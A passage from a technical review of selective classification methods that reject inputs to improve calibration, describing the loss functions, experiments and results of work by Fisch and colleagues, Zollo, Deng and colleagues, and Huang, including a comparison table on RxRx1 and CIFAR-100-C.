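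Fisch and colleagues train the rejector on a loss related to MMCE, the calibration penalty without bins. Let c_i be 1 if prediction i is right and 0 if it is wrong, s_i its confidence, and g_i a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the rejector favours accepting it. The main part of the loss is the square root of

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − s_i)² (c_j − s_j)² g_i g_j k(s_i, s_j)

where k is large when two confidences are close. A second term stops the rejector from rejecting everything.

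This loss is an upper bound on the quantity to be minimised, but it also penalises inputs for being hard to predict. In the example, (c − s)² averages 0.24 for the perfectly calibrated hard inputs and 0.046 for the miscalibrated easy ones. The factor k may partly offset this bias towards easy inputs, because it penalises accepting many inputs of similar confidence.

The rejector is a small network that uses the classifier's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. To prepare it for shifts, Fisch and colleagues trained it on many altered versions of the data, concentrating on those with the highest calibration error. For images, they used rotations, contrast changes and similar edits. For lung scans, they varied the share of scans from each of 33 hospitals.

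They tested the rejectors on CIFAR-10C, on a similarly corrupted version of ImageNet, and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital that had not supplied training data. They report that calibration error, averaged over coverages, was 18% to 25% lower than with standard baselines such as rejecting the least confident inputs. The Brier score on accepted inputs also improved. They did not measure selective risk, so it is unclear how many more errors the system accepted.

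On the lung scans, rejecting by confidence mainly kept patients with low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate number of those who developed cancer. The new rejector accepted patients whose range of risks was close to that of all patients, and it rejected relatively fewer cancer cases. The method depends on altering data in ways that resemble the real shift, which may be hard to do outside image tasks.

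### Fitting the rejector and the recalibrator together

Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier's confidence unchanged while the rejector trains. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, instead fit a rejector g and a recalibrator h at the same time. The recalibrator is temperature scaling, or a logistic curve (Platt scaling) for two classes. The loss on accepted inputs is

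−Σ_i g_i [c_i log h_i + (1 − c_i) log(1 − h_i)] / Σ_i g_i

where h_i is the recalibrated confidence. An added penalty, λ(β − average g)², keeps coverage near a target β.

The theoretical argument uses a two-class problem with some outliers that the classifier always gets wrong. A suitable temperature makes the confidence accurate on ordinary inputs, but no positive temperature can do this for the outliers. Rejecting the outliers and rescaling the rest can reduce the calibration error to 0, but neither rejection nor recalibration can do so alone. In this example, rejecting inputs to improve calibration also removes errors.

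For their tests on familiar data, Zollo and colleagues used 1,000 labelled patches from Camelyon17 and 2,000 ImageNet images, with coverage between 75% and 90%. Joint fitting beat every recalibrator used alone in seven of eight combinations of dataset and coverage. They also tried a neural network as a recalibrator, with the same inputs and design as the rejector. On ImageNet, its ECE was 0.26, about ten times that of the other methods. A recalibrator could in principle use the same information as a rejector, but it may be much harder to fit with little data.

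The next experiments used shifted data. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells that received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, and its test images come from different experimental batches from the training images. CLIP was the classifier for CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. The first two rows of the table show results at full coverage, and the other rows show averages over coverages from 50% to 100%.

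| Method | RxRx1: ECE | RxRx1: accuracy | CIFAR-100-C: ECE | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.308 | 27.4% | 0.071 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, then rejecting low confidence | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Recalibrator fitted first, then rejector | 0.036 | 21.9% | 0.030 | 50.7% |
| Both fitted together | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

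On both RxRx1 and CIFAR-100-C, rejecting low-confidence inputs gave the highest accuracy but raised the ECE above that of temperature scaling alone. The rejectors trained for calibration lowered the ECE but were less accurate than confidence-based rejection. On RxRx1, the predictions they accepted were also less accurate than predictions on the full set. Joint fitting outperformed fitting in sequence only on CIFAR-100-C. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the shift in RxRx1 changed the best temperature for the accepted inputs.

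Log loss probably contributes to the poor accuracy on RxRx1, because it is low for predictions that are reliably wrong as well as for those that are reliably right. A calibrated confidence of 0.1 has an expected log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a confidence of 0.5. When most predictions are wrong, a rejector can therefore reduce the loss by keeping inputs that the classifier almost always gets wrong and discarding those it gets right more often. Zollo and colleagues observed that the RxRx1 rejector tended to discard the more confident predictions, which were also more accurate.

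This is a direct conflict over which inputs to reject, but it may not require worse calibration. In the comparison, the temperature was fitted before the low-confidence inputs were rejected. A developer could reject those inputs first and then recalibrate the rest, without changing which predictions the system accepts.

Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, applies rejection for calibration to Bayesian neural networks, which use a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Huang trains these networks to be less confident on unfamiliar images, which can worsen calibration on familiar ones. Huang then adds a rejector for inputs where confidence and accuracy are likely to differ.

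*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) instead lets the system give several possible classes for an accepted input. One threshold determines which inputs to accept, and another determines which classes to include. The method aims to keep the sets of classes small while meeting separate requirements for coverage and for risk on the accepted inputs.
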